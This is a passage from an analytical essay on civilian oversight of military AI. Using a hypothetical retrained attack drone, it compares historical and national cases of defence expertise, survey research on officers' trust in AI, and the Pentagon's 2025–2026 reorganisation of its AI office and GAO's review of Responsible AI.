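Friend and Weiner measure control by whether civilians can put their preferences into practice. This works well when a preference stays fixed, as Obama's did on nuclear weapons, but it is harder to apply when leaders change their minds. On cyber operations, the threat changed over the years, and outside observers can't easily tell whether a president who comes to favour attacks was persuaded by a good argument or deferred to the military. Rumsfeld had no settled view of special operations to begin with, so the military had no preference to override. All three cases also come from a country where the armed forces are unusually popular.

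### McNamara's analysts and the B-70 bomber

The best-known American counterexample is from the 1960s. Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, built a staff of civilian analysts, headed by Alain Enthoven, who compared weapons by what they cost and what they could achieve. *Oral History Transcript* (Enthoven, 1968), an interview recorded as Enthoven was leaving office, describes a career that resembles the thought experiment with the twenty engineers. From 1956 he did research for the Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a think tank. He joined the Defense Department in 1960 and became McNamara's deputy comptroller for systems analysis a year later. He brought much of his knowledge with him, but he now worked for the official who had to judge the Air Force's requests.

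One of those requests was for the B-70, a bomber designed to fly at three times the speed of sound. The analysts asked how much it would add to the country's ability to strike back after a Soviet attack. Enthoven later explained in American Heritage's *Why military can't get figures right* that the aircraft was extremely expensive and that the Soviet Union could destroy it on the ground or shoot it down with surface-to-air missiles. Kennedy and McNamara decided against a B-70 fleet and sped up production of the submarine-launched Polaris missile and the land-based Minuteman. To help pay for these missiles, they retired the older B-47 bombers, which they thought a missile attack could easily destroy.

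Enthoven's general test was whether a force had reached the flat part of a curve, where each extra weapon adds little. Suppose a missile has an even chance of destroying its target, and there are 100 targets. A hundred missiles would destroy about 50 of them, 200 about 75, 300 about 88 and 400 about 94. The fourth hundred costs as much as the first but destroys only about six more targets. A civilian can make this argument without disputing an officer's account of how the missile works, as long as the accuracy figure is right.

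The analysts still relied partly on the services for such figures. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cost/Effectiveness* describes the standard format in which the Army, Navy and Air Force sent data to McNamara. The format included the approved programme, the service's preferred version, the Joint Chiefs' recommendation and any other alternatives, with a forecast of forces for each. The analysts' advantage came more from comparing the options and questioning the assumptions than from having their own data.

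They also had a secretary who used their work. *Civilian control*, a book chapter on the reforms, describes how McNamara and his deputy centralised authority to an unprecedented degree and tied analysis to the budget. Acquisition Talk's *The false efficiency of systems analysis* (2021) quotes the political scientist Robert Art, who argued that McNamara freed himself from the usual dependence on the knowledge of officers and career civil servants. By demanding a kind of analysis that only he and a small staff could do well, he turned the old experts into novices. Some of those who lost influence were civilians, so holding a civilian post did not protect experts whose skills the secretary didn't value.

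The analysts deserve only part of the credit for the B-70 decision. President Eisenhower, who had no such office but had been a general, had already cut the programme back to a prototype in 1959. In 1962 the House Armed Services Committee tried to order the administration to spend more on the aircraft, and it backed down only after Kennedy intervened. Analysis gave McNamara reasons he could defend in public and a better use for the money, but he also needed a president who would support him.

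The analysts had many critics. Time's *Too Little McNamara?*, a review of the book by Enthoven and his colleague Wayne Smith, lists the former Air Force chief Curtis LeMay among those who attacked McNamara's Pentagon. Much of the criticism concerned the TFX, later the F-111, an aircraft meant for both the Air Force and the Navy. The New York Review of Books reports that McNamara and other civilians overruled repeated recommendations from the military's selection board and gave the contract to General Dynamics. McNamara's deputy had previously been a lawyer for the company. At a 1967 hearing, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD programs are over-analyzed, yet decisions remain superficial and shallow* (2022), Senator Henry Jackson told Enthoven that the key question was whether a common aircraft would meet both services' needs.

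The TFX did not perform very well. Enthoven and Smith admitted that it "has not been a success", but Time reports that they blamed McNamara for letting the services demand more of it than one aircraft could deliver. That explanation is convenient for two of his analysts, but it is also plausible. If it is correct, McNamara needed to overrule the services more often. Either way, the TFX shows that civilians who can overrule officers can also be wrong.

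McNamara's Pentagon used the analysts heavily on weapons and budgets but very little on the conduct of the Vietnam War. They stayed largely outside the main decisions, and the Joint Chiefs dismissed the informal studies that Enthoven offered. Some civilian victories over the services were also temporary. In a study of civil-military disputes over weapons, Hodgson traces how political leaders cancelled another bomber, the B-1, and a later administration revived it.

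McNamara's record shows that American leaders don't always defer to the military when they have independent advice. It is consistent with a weaker version of Friend and Weiner's argument, that independent experts matter when a leader wants to use them and has the authority to do so. The drone official's new engineer would likewise be useful to a sceptical official, but an indifferent one could easily ignore the engineer's advice.

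### India: civilian officials without the expertise

India has put civilian officials firmly in charge of its armed forces, but critics say that many of those officials know too little about defence. The political scientist Anit Mukherjee calls the result an "absent dialogue". At the launch of his book of that name, Mukherjee distinguished the basic problem of controlling the military from further questions such as its effectiveness, according to Brookings' *The Absent Dialogue* (2020). India solved the basic problem but did much worse on effectiveness.

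*Towards control and effectiveness* (2022), an article on India's defence ministry, names three causes: a lack of civilian expertise, bureaucratic procedures between officials and officers, and the military's autonomy. These causes can reinforce each other. An official who can't judge a plan on its merits can still send the file back or delay the money, and the services learn to settle everything else among themselves. A summary of Mukherjee's book by his institute, RSIS (2019), describes civilian control in India as "formal and ritualistic".

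*Book Review*, a review of Mukherjee's work, explains that weapons procurement and the services' ability to fight together both suffered. Procurement stalled because of a mix of military autonomy, uninformed civilians and an excessive desire for self-sufficiency. Rivalry between the services grew worse because no civilian stepped in to settle it. Brooks adds that some civil servants discount what officers tell them as parochial.

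India's defence ministry has authority over military officers, and they obey, but it lacks much of the knowledge it needs to oversee them. Politicians have had little reason to fix this. Brookings' *What Indian politicians, bureaucrats and military really think about each other* finds that politicians are largely content with formal control, even though defence took about 12% of central government spending in 2018–19.

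A civilian office given responsibility for military AI may still lack the expertise the job requires. *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned* (Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey, 2019) compared the defence ministries of India, Israel, Poland, Spain and Taiwan. India's was the only one in which civilian department heads and other leaders outnumbered military ones, but some civilian staff across these ministries lacked the right qualifications for defence work.

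Mukherjee's work supports the view that oversight improves an armed force only when the overseers have expertise. The support is limited because India's problems have several causes, and studying one country can't separate them. The government has since begun reforms, but the complaint persists. The National Maritime Foundation's *Civil–military Dissonance* (2026) attacks a wholly civilian bureaucracy of "dubious expertise". The foundation is a naval think tank, and Indian officers have long resented the civil service, so the paper is better evidence of that grievance than of how much officials know.

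### Latin America: control without much knowledge

David Pion-Berlin, who studies Latin American armed forces, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In 2005 he argued that civilians there did not need to spend time understanding strategy, training, budgets or doctrine. His main example, quoted in Bennett's *The Trinity* (2007), was that Central American governments had largely brought their armies under civilian rule despite a "complete absence" of civilian defence expertise.

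Civilian leaders in Latin America could keep soldiers out of politics without knowing much about defence, because doing so takes mostly political skill. *Attention Deficits* (Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas, 2007) lists the methods: rewarding and punishing officers, dividing them, buying them off or containing them. Governments across the region also shrank their armed forces without much knowledge of defence. They cut bases, programmes and payrolls to meet economic targets, respond to pressure from international lenders and free money for other uses.

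Latin American politicians could know little about defence without much risk because their countries faced few foreign threats. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas argue that if Chile's armed forces stopped all territorial defence for a week, probably nothing would happen. Voters also gave politicians no reason to learn, because few of them worked in defence. In 2005 defence employed about 0.2% of Argentina's workforce, compared with 2.3% in the United States. Neither condition holds for the larger military powers now buying autonomous weapons.

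Even in Latin America the approach caused problems. Pion-Berlin and Trinkunas write that defence policy, unlike obedience, can't be "bought on the cheap". Legislators in most of the region could not see an itemised defence budget, so they could hardly check it for waste or fraud. The less interest civilians took, the more the military managed itself, which could eventually weaken civilian control too. Bruneau and Goetze (2006), in *Civilian-Military Relations in Latin America*, had already objected to Pion-Berlin's argument on similar grounds. They thought civilians had to know enough to tell both whether the armed forces were obeying and whether they were doing what the country required of them.

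Much of this disagreement is about the goal. Expertise doesn't appear to be necessary for preventing coups, and Bruneau and Goetze's argument concerns whether the armed forces do their jobs well. More recent work on the region tends to start from their position. *Binding militaries to democratic concepts* (2025), a study of Brazil and Chile, assumes, without setting out to prove, that civilian input into policy is necessary but not sufficient for an effective military. Civilians can also gain knowledge through routine contact with the military. Pion-Berlin describes how Argentina's defence ministry set up procedures that bring civilian and military officials together regularly, which is roughly what Mukherjee found missing in India.

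Pion-Berlin's later work gives expertise a bigger role than his 2005 article did. In the five-country comparison, he and his colleagues argue that ministries short of civilian experts appoint officers who know more. Serving or retired officers have made up 88% of Taiwan's defence ministers since its transition to democracy and 67% of Israel's since its founding. In the United States, Britain and France, civilians held an average of 87% of the leadership posts that the law did not reserve for the military. Appointing officers could also cause the shortage of civilian experts, since civilians have little reason to study defence if officers get the jobs.

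If Pion-Berlin and colleagues are right, a shortage of civilian expertise can eventually determine where the experts work. A ministry that can't find a civilian to evaluate the retrained drone may appoint an officer from the service that wants it, and the official will then be asking that service to check itself.

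## When the uniformed services hold the expertise

If the drone's twenty engineers join the military service that flies it, they will hold ranks, and the officers above them will write their evaluations. The civilian official who has to approve the retrained software can get answers from engineers with a legal duty to obey, but those engineers belong to the service that asked for the approval.

### From the unit to the defence secretary

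An American unit sends information about a weapon in use by two routes, which meet only near the top of the defence department. Reports on operations go to a combatant command, the headquarters that runs operations in a region or a field such as cyber, and from there to the defence secretary, usually with the Joint Staff's help. Reports on equipment go to the military service that trains the unit and buys its drones, and then up through the service's civilian secretary.

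One of the drones might hit a civilian truck behind a ridge. The sergeant who launched it would find out only if somebody saw the wreck or the drone sent back video before it hit, because an attack drone that destroys itself also destroys any record it hasn't transmitted. If the video survives, the unit might attribute the strike to an operator's mistake, a software fault or a truck that looked military. The engineers will probably hear about it only if the unit blames the software.

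One unit can't learn much from its own strikes. In the hypothetical trials, retraining raised the share of civilian trucks that the drone mistook for armour from 2% to 10%. Suppose each unit's drones come across ten civilian trucks a month and the errors are independent. The chance that a unit has at least one error in a month is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, with the old software and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with the new. About a third of units would therefore see no errors with the new software, and nearly a fifth would see at least one with the old. Twenty units together come across 200 trucks a month, and their expected number of errors rises from 4 to 20, an increase that is very hard to attribute to chance.

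So whoever collects the reports from all 20 units knows something that no operator knows. When the services hold the expertise, a military staff collects the reports and also writes the summary. The staff may give the 20 trucks their own paragraph or include them only in a success rate based on thousands of strikes. The defence secretary can demand the full records, but has little reason to do so without knowing that somebody counted the trucks.

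### The case for experts in uniform

Experts who serve alongside operators hear things that a test report may leave out. For example, drone crews may prefer to launch at dusk, when trucks and armoured vehicles look alike on camera, or may ignore a warning that comes on too often. Hegseth made a similar argument for bringing engineers and operators closer together. He told troops in September 2026 that the lesson of Ukraine is the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

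Officers also have to answer questions, because American military law makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order or make a false official statement. A contractor's engineer can also be prosecuted for lying to the government, but the government may need a contract clause to make the engineer answer at all. The secretary can order a general to hand over the trial results by Friday. The official with the drone has less power, because an under secretary is outside the operational chain of command and may have to go through the secretary or the service.

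Finally, an officer has no shares in the manufacturer and no trade secrets to protect, and people in the officer's own service may die if the drone fails. The service can also give its training data to another service's engineers without worrying about a competitor.

These advantages help civilians get answers and enforce a refusal more than they help them know what to ask or check what the service says.

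### Secrecy and the service's own programmes

The services have a good reason to classify the drone's mistakes. An enemy who learned that the drone confuses some trucks with armour could use this to disguise vehicles or lure the drone into hitting civilians. The records an overseer most needs are therefore among those the services have the strongest reason to keep secret. The official may be cleared to read them, while an engineer in another department who could interpret them is not. Outside advisers faced a similar problem because Cyber Command controlled information about offensive operations.

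A service also wants its own programmes to survive, and this can affect a report even when nobody has been bribed. The officers who argued for the drone may have spent years on it, and their next promotions may depend on it. If the drone is cancelled, another service may get the money. Feaver's theory would predict that such officers test harder for faults that could kill the drone's operators than for faults that could lead a civilian to cancel it.

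A rival can correct some of this. Today a combatant command that receives a bad drone has reason to complain about the service that bought it, much as British air defence commanders complained about the bombers' plans for Window. The official benefits from these disputes even without understanding the software.

### Officers who support weapons they don't trust

An official who can't interpret the trial results might ask a senior officer whether the drone is any good. Research by Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College suggests that the officer's answer may depend on how the official asks.

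*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes an October 2023 survey of officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. The experiment had five groups. Four read about an AI technology that made either tactical or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth, a baseline group, read a description that omitted these features. The officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

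Officers were most wary of AI that made strategic decisions under machine oversight. Their trust was 18.8% lower than in the baseline group, and their support was 18.3% lower. When humans oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 10.5% lower. The case closest to the drone is tactical decisions under machine oversight, where support was significantly higher than trust. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace ways of fighting that go against their preferences.

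A less worrying explanation is that an officer can reasonably support a weapon that isn't trustworthy yet, in the hope that more testing will improve it. The survey asked about support, which is a weaker commitment than signing an approval. A gap between two averages also doesn't show how many officers would approve something they distrusted. Lushenko used a convenience sample, surveying the officers within reach, so they don't represent the whole military.

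A second experiment that month, at the same two colleges, tested what makes officers trust AI. Nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings, according to *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024). Each officer read nine scenarios about a large war in which the Army uses a new AI technology. The scenarios randomly varied nine features, including the technology's precision and autonomy, who regulated it, and the number of civilians killed. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the full results, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust).

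| Feature of the scenario | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Shared control between human and machine | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| US regulation | 0.66 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

Full autonomy lowered trust, but officers still leaned slightly towards trusting such systems, scoring just above the midpoint of 0.5. Civilian deaths lowered trust far more. In the statistical model, going from the fewest deaths to the most reduced it by 0.31, compared with 0.09 for going from shared control to full autonomy.

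Lushenko emphasises the effect of international regulation, but American regulation had about as large an effect, and the difference was not statistically significant. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, but that result was not significant at the usual 5% level, and it compares officers with different opinions rather than testing the effect of approval. The paper presents its findings as about strategic decisions, but its scenarios described a technology used by troops, so the findings are more relevant to the drone than the title suggests.

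These officers do not seem to accept whatever a machine produces, and they show the concern for civilians that an overseer would hope for. But they can only weigh errors that somebody shows them. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% for strike systems with no human to hold accountable. The retrained drone, at 97% accuracy, would meet that standard while mistaking one truck in ten for a target.

### How the services make AI specialists, and lose them

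Officers can advise on software only if the services train and keep people who understand it. Each service is doing this separately. The Army has a new occupational code, 49B, for AI and machine learning. In 2024, the Navy created a Robotics Warfare Specialist rating, its term for an enlisted job. The Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force have their own tracks, according to *The Pentagon Needs AI Talent, but Can’t Attract & Keep It*, a 2026 brief from ARI, an AI policy advocacy group.

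The brief describes several ways the services waste the people they have. The Navy's rating accepted transfers from only seven existing jobs, so sailors in other jobs could not transfer, however well they programmed. The services have no system for lending specialists to one another. The department also lacks comprehensive data on which specialists leave and why. ARI considers the Army's new field, and its direct commissions for a few senior technologists, too small to meet the needs of the wider force.

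There are no good headcounts of the services' AI specialists, which is consistent with GAO's 2023 finding that the Defense Department could not fully identify its AI workforce. Without those counts, nobody can say whether the services have enough specialists to assign some to checking weapons rather than building and operating them.

Promotion is another obstacle. ARI cites a 2021 report in which researchers heard that sailors who developed AI skills instead of serving in traditional roles became "unpromotable". The evidence is anecdotal and five years old, but the incentive is easy to understand because military careers have long rewarded command. Rotating officers between postings makes it even harder to build expertise. If the manufacturer retrained the drone every three months, an officer on a two-year posting would see eight versions and then hand over to a successor who had seen none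 of them.

In September 2026 Hegseth announced new occupational frameworks in each military department to create career paths for what he called "autonomous warfighters". The plan could keep more technical people in uniform, but it appears to be aimed mainly at people who use autonomous systems. Someone can fly a drone well without knowing how to judge whether the images used to train it were representative. A dedicated career field also gives its members a stake in the technology, which may make it harder for them to recommend cancelling an autonomous weapon.

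### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and the planned command

The Pentagon wants to expand its autonomous forces quickly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops, tests and fields large numbers of drones and other uncrewed systems, has about $225 million in fiscal 2026. The Pentagon has requested roughly $55 billion for 2027, more than 240 times as much.

Senator Joni Ernst raised the increase at a hearing in May 2026, reported in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. She said the department was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace Directive 3000.09 was not designed for, and asked whether it had formally reviewed its rules. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, replied that the framework "absolutely needs updating". Michael is one of the civilians who approve autonomous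 weapons before development, so at least one responsible official saw the problem. He mostly cited new threats and lessons from the war with Iran, and he expected policy to change more often in future.

Hegseth went further on 30 September and announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Combatant commands mostly use forces that the services train and equip, but this one would also have some of the services' own powers, including over what to buy, as Special Operations Command already does. Peniston (2026) reports in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the new command would be the military's twelfth combatant command. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a similar command, under a four-star general, into its version of the annual defence bill, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant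 command*.

Most of this is still a plan. A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command, and its two leaders report directly to Hegseth. Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, handles risk and resources, and Max Strasiser, a serving Navy SEAL senior chief, handles operational problems. On 30 November they sent senior Pentagon leaders a one-page memo of deadlines, which Vincent obtained.

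Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth also wants each service to set up its own component of the command. The Army has separately ordered a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle did not name its leader in the order, according to Scanlon (2026) in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*.

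| Body or post | Position in early December 2026 | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Exists, with about $225 million for fiscal 2026 | Congress decides on the request for 2027 |
| Project Agincourt | Exists | Consult Congress on the new command's powers by 31 December |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Approved mission, but no law establishing it | Begin initial operations by 1 October 2027 |
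| Its first permanent commander | Vacant | Pentagon sends the president its choice by 7 January 2027 |
| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | Army secretary's order of 1 October | Vice chief of staff sets it up |
| Robotics career fields | Deadline of 4 December for instructions to the services | Services create the fields |

A four-star officer, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would lead the new command. Combatant commanders answer to the defence secretary and, through the secretary, to the president. In Vincent's accounts of the speech and the memo, Hegseth is the only civilian with a clear supervisory role. In practice, supervision would depend heavily on which civilian staff could see the command's records.

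Congress could require such a staff by law, as it did for Special Operations Command, though that office became the command's advocate. If Congress passes no legislation, the memo provides that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Vincent reports that a new combatant command must be authorised by law, so delegation might produce something less than a full command, but also without any conditions Congress would have attached. Congress would still control the money. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

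Hegseth's plan to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" could matter more for oversight than the commander's rank. Today the service that buys the drone and the command that uses it report separately, so each can expose the other's mistakes. A command that did both would get the sergeant's video to the engineers sooner, and they might fix the truck errors within weeks. But it would also have chosen the drone, collected the strike records and written the summary for Hegseth. Its one-sentence mission statement can't cover everything it does, but the sentence is about building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and it gives the commander no reason to look for problems.

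Rivalry between the services and the new command could still help civilians oversee the command. The services stand to lose money and programmes to it, and their own drone specialists would be well placed to criticise its weapons. That check would work only if the services could see the command's data and kept enough specialists to interpret it.

### Unit 8200

Israel has relied on expertise inside its armed forces for much longer. Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, recruits technically gifted conscripts and builds much of its own software. The Hoover Institution notes that Israeli forces have used AI to identify and locate Hamas's leaders and command centres.

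The most detailed public account of such a system is an April 2024 report by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. They interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, software that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Guardian, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, attributed the system to Unit 8200. The officers said the army approved wide use of the software after intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90% of the time. The army disputed this description and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers were right, the military built the software, chose the test and decided that one error in ten was acceptable.

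Very little is publicly known about what Israel's civilian ministers saw. The officers described choices by commanders and intelligence staff but did not describe a minister reviewing the error rate. Ministers may have received full briefings that remain secret. Yoav Gallant, the defence minister at the time, was a retired general and may have known what to ask. The case shows how much a military unit can build and approve by itself, but not whether civilians failed to supervise it.

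Unit 8200 also depended on a foreign company, Microsoft. In August 2025 the Guardian and the two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft reviewed its business records, said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report, and in September cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. It said it had not looked at the customer's data. Microsoft could refuse to supply the service, but it could not tell from its own records how the unit had used the calls.

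## When civilian defence offices hold the expertise

Suppose the drone's twenty engineers join a civilian office at the Pentagon instead. None of the armed services controls their promotions, and the official who has to approve the drone can call them into a meeting without asking a general. But they may miss the truck errors if the office assigns them other work, and the official may not hear about any errors they find if the office reports to someone else.

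### What an expert office can do for the official

A defence secretary can refuse any weapon but has no time to design a test for one. Specialists can design tests in advance. They could require every image-recognition model to come with error rates for each type of object. The drone's summary page would then show the error rate of ten trucks in a hundred, even if the defence secretary never thought to ask for it. The standard also covers weapons the specialists never examine.

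They can also judge whether the evidence is good enough. Ten errors in a test of 100 trucks are consistent with a true error rate of about 5% to 18%. With 1,000 trucks and the same share of errors, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%. A statistician can calculate these ranges in a minute, but they apply only if the test trucks resemble those in the region where the drone will fly.

A central office can also compare services. An error rate of 10% looks much worse if another service's drone has a rate of 3% on the same images. But comparisons need common records, and the Defense Department hasn't always kept them. In a review of federal AI purchases, GAO found that defence officials weren't prepared to share lessons through a government-wide repository because department policy did not require anyone to collect them. Such lessons can include which contract terms on testing and data rights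 worked.

Finally, specialists can give the official an alternative to rejecting the drone outright, by explaining which restrictions or extra trials would make it acceptable. This can work without the office having a veto, but only if the official listens.

### From the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to the CDAO

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, created in June 2018, was the Defense Department's first central AI office. It reported to the chief information officer, who runs the department's networks. According to the Congressional Research Service, it coordinated AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. Its early work included predicting when equipment would need maintenance and helping with disaster relief. Its first director, Jack Shanahan, was an Air Force general, so a central defence office may still be led by a military officer.

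In December 2021 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, ordered the creation of the CDAO to succeed it. The office also absorbed the department's digital service, its chief data officer's staff and two large programmes: Maven, which finds objects in images and video, and Advana, a data platform. It reached full capacity in 2022 and reported to Hicks, who later said she had wanted it to be "empowered". It had powers over policy, research and buying, which the department normally divides among three under secretaries, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it's 'demoting AI'* (2025) points out.

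The office's charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), went further on paper. The office's head, the CDAO, reported directly to the defence secretary and could set policy for the whole department, obtain reports from other offices and use the secretary's authority within the CDAO's field. The charter listed no specific power to halt a weapon.

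It also limited how the office could raise an alarm. The CDAO had to coordinate new policy with other offices, write to the military services through their civilian secretaries, and deal with most of Congress through the department's legislative affairs staff. If one of the engineers found the truck errors, the official way to tell a Senate committee would be through people who had never seen the test results.

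### The move in August 2025

On 14 August 2025 Hicks's successor, Stephen Feinberg, put the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In a memo obtained by DefenseScoop and reported in *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise*, Feinberg wrote that "all actions must accelerate, not impede" the fielding of AI. He gave Michael 60 days to produce an AI strategy and 120 days to propose changes to the CDAO's charter, and required monthly progress reports.

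Supporters of the move thought the department had too many innovation offices. Mike Brown, who once ran the Defense Innovation Unit (the Pentagon's link to commercial technology firms), told Air & Space Forces Magazine that "1,000 flowers" had bloomed and the result was confusing. Andrew Mapes, then the CDAO's acting second-in-command, defended the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying the office no longer had to maintain its own business staff and could concentrate on delivering software.

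Critics expected the opposite. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that taking away an office's direct line to the top signals to the force that the office's work isn't a priority. Radha Plumb, a former head of the CDAO, and Horowitz warned in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025) that the military would go on treating AI as a research project and that the CDAO's work would get stuck in the ordinary budget process. As evidence of what the CDAO could do with direct access, they cite a data-sharing system for military headquarters that reached a first working version in eighteen months.

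The Defense Innovation Unit once reported to the same under secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought this "impeded its influence", according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress then passed a law making the unit's director report directly to the defence secretary, and it could do the same for the CDAO.

Both sides argued mainly about speed, which is a separate question from whether the move makes AI easier to check. I think the move's main drawback for checking AI is the loss of equal rank.

 

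The Department of Defense memo *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) had the CDAO lead policy on AI safety with the research under secretary and the testing office. If the CDAO thought the research office was rushing a model, it could appeal to the deputy secretary. Now Michael, the research under secretary, can settle such a dispute alone, and Feinberg, the deputy secretary, may never learn of it. By contrast, the dispute over Window reached Churchill because neither group of commanders could overrule the other.

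The CDAO's specialists now work for Michael, which could make his reviews of autonomous weapons before development better informed. But the under secretaries who sign off before fielding have to borrow those specialists from him, and he may already have backed the weapon.

### Speeding up AI and checking it

From the start, the CDAO's charter made it responsible both for accelerating the use of AI and for AI assurance, the work of establishing that a system does what it should. An organisation chart (CDAO, 2025) shows a single deputy for "Acquisition & Assurance".

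There is a decent case for combining delivery and oversight. People who deliver software see it early, when faults are easier to fix, and a service may share its files more readily with an office that gives it useful tools. The department's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI", its name for making AI safe and trustworthy, also presented safety as a way to speed up adoption, since soldiers are quicker to use software they trust.

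The jobs conflict when time is short. An engineer with ten days left in the month could install a new model, which would improve the office's next progress report, or test an old one on trucks, which might delay a weapon. If the engineer's superiors count only installations, the engineer will probably put off the test. In Feaver's terms this isn't shirking, because the engineer is doing what the superiors asked.

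Hegseth made the imbalance worse with the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January. He told the office to act as a "Wartime CDAO", rank AI projects by speed and impact, and put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of public release. The metrics he ordered cover deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but not the number of errors. He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. That may well be true of a tool that drafts contracts, but it is much harder to defend for the drone, and Hegseth did not distinguish between the two.

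The strategy also changed the meaning of Responsible AI, which until then had meant applying the department's 2020 ethical principles through testing, training and monitoring. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Hegseth instead called for models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and ordered contracts to allow "any lawful use". He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" and told it to bring existing AI policy into line.

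Hegseth did not explicitly repeal the 2020 principles, and GAO still used them to define Responsible AI in October 2026. But a model could meet his description by having no political slant and no usage restrictions, and still misidentify one truck in ten as an armoured vehicle.

He also listed testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers". Michael was to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that isn't in law. Taken literally, that could include Directive 3000.09, which is department policy. The strategy doesn't mention the directive, which has its own waiver procedure. Michael therefore supervises both the office that leads on AI safety and the board that can waive safety rules.

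Under the strategy, the CDAO may order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who denies the office's own requests must justify the denial to Michael within seven days. Hegseth wanted developers to have the data, but the same power could greatly help an overseer, such as an office seeking the drone's strike records from a reluctant service.

### What GAO found in October 2026

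GAO spent two years examining how the department carries out its Responsible AI policy. It surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, three defence agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one AI use, such as automatic target recognition. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

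| Subject | Answers about the ten AI uses |
|---|---|
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Operational risks | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | 4 had none |

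GAO cautions that the answers don't represent the whole department. The components had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. The answers are also self-reported. Even so, it is worrying that three components didn't know whether anyone would monitor a system after deployment, since monitoring is how an overseer would learn that retraining had gone wrong.

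Two of the written answers are directly relevant to the drone. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified systems, which hold much of the data on weapons. The Air Force complained that it could learn too little about the data and algorithms used in companies' proprietary models.

The central office had little capacity to help. In 2023 the department had authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including an AI ethicist. Only three were filled in February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. That is one person for every 126 reported uses. The department leaves most of the detailed work to the components, so the three were never supposed to review every system, but they would struggle even to advise on every one.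 In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were still incomplete.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the components are supposed to solve shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Some of that was also safety work, so the lapse looks more like a result of too few people than of putting speed ahead of caution. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council still has no charter, and GAO thinks it could lapse again.

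The move to Michael's office only partly explains these problems, because the dates only partly fit. The council stopped meeting while the CDAO still reported to the deputy secretary, and resumed in the month of the move. GAO's survey closed on the day Feinberg signed his memo, so the answers mostly describe the old arrangement. DefenseScoop had also reported an exodus of senior leaders and technical staff in the months before. Direct access to the deputy secretary evidently did not protect the office's safety work. The vacancies are stronger evidence against the move, because CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill them during the restructuring that followed.

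GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The department agreed to both recommendations by email, but GAO still listed them as open in late October and gave no completion date.

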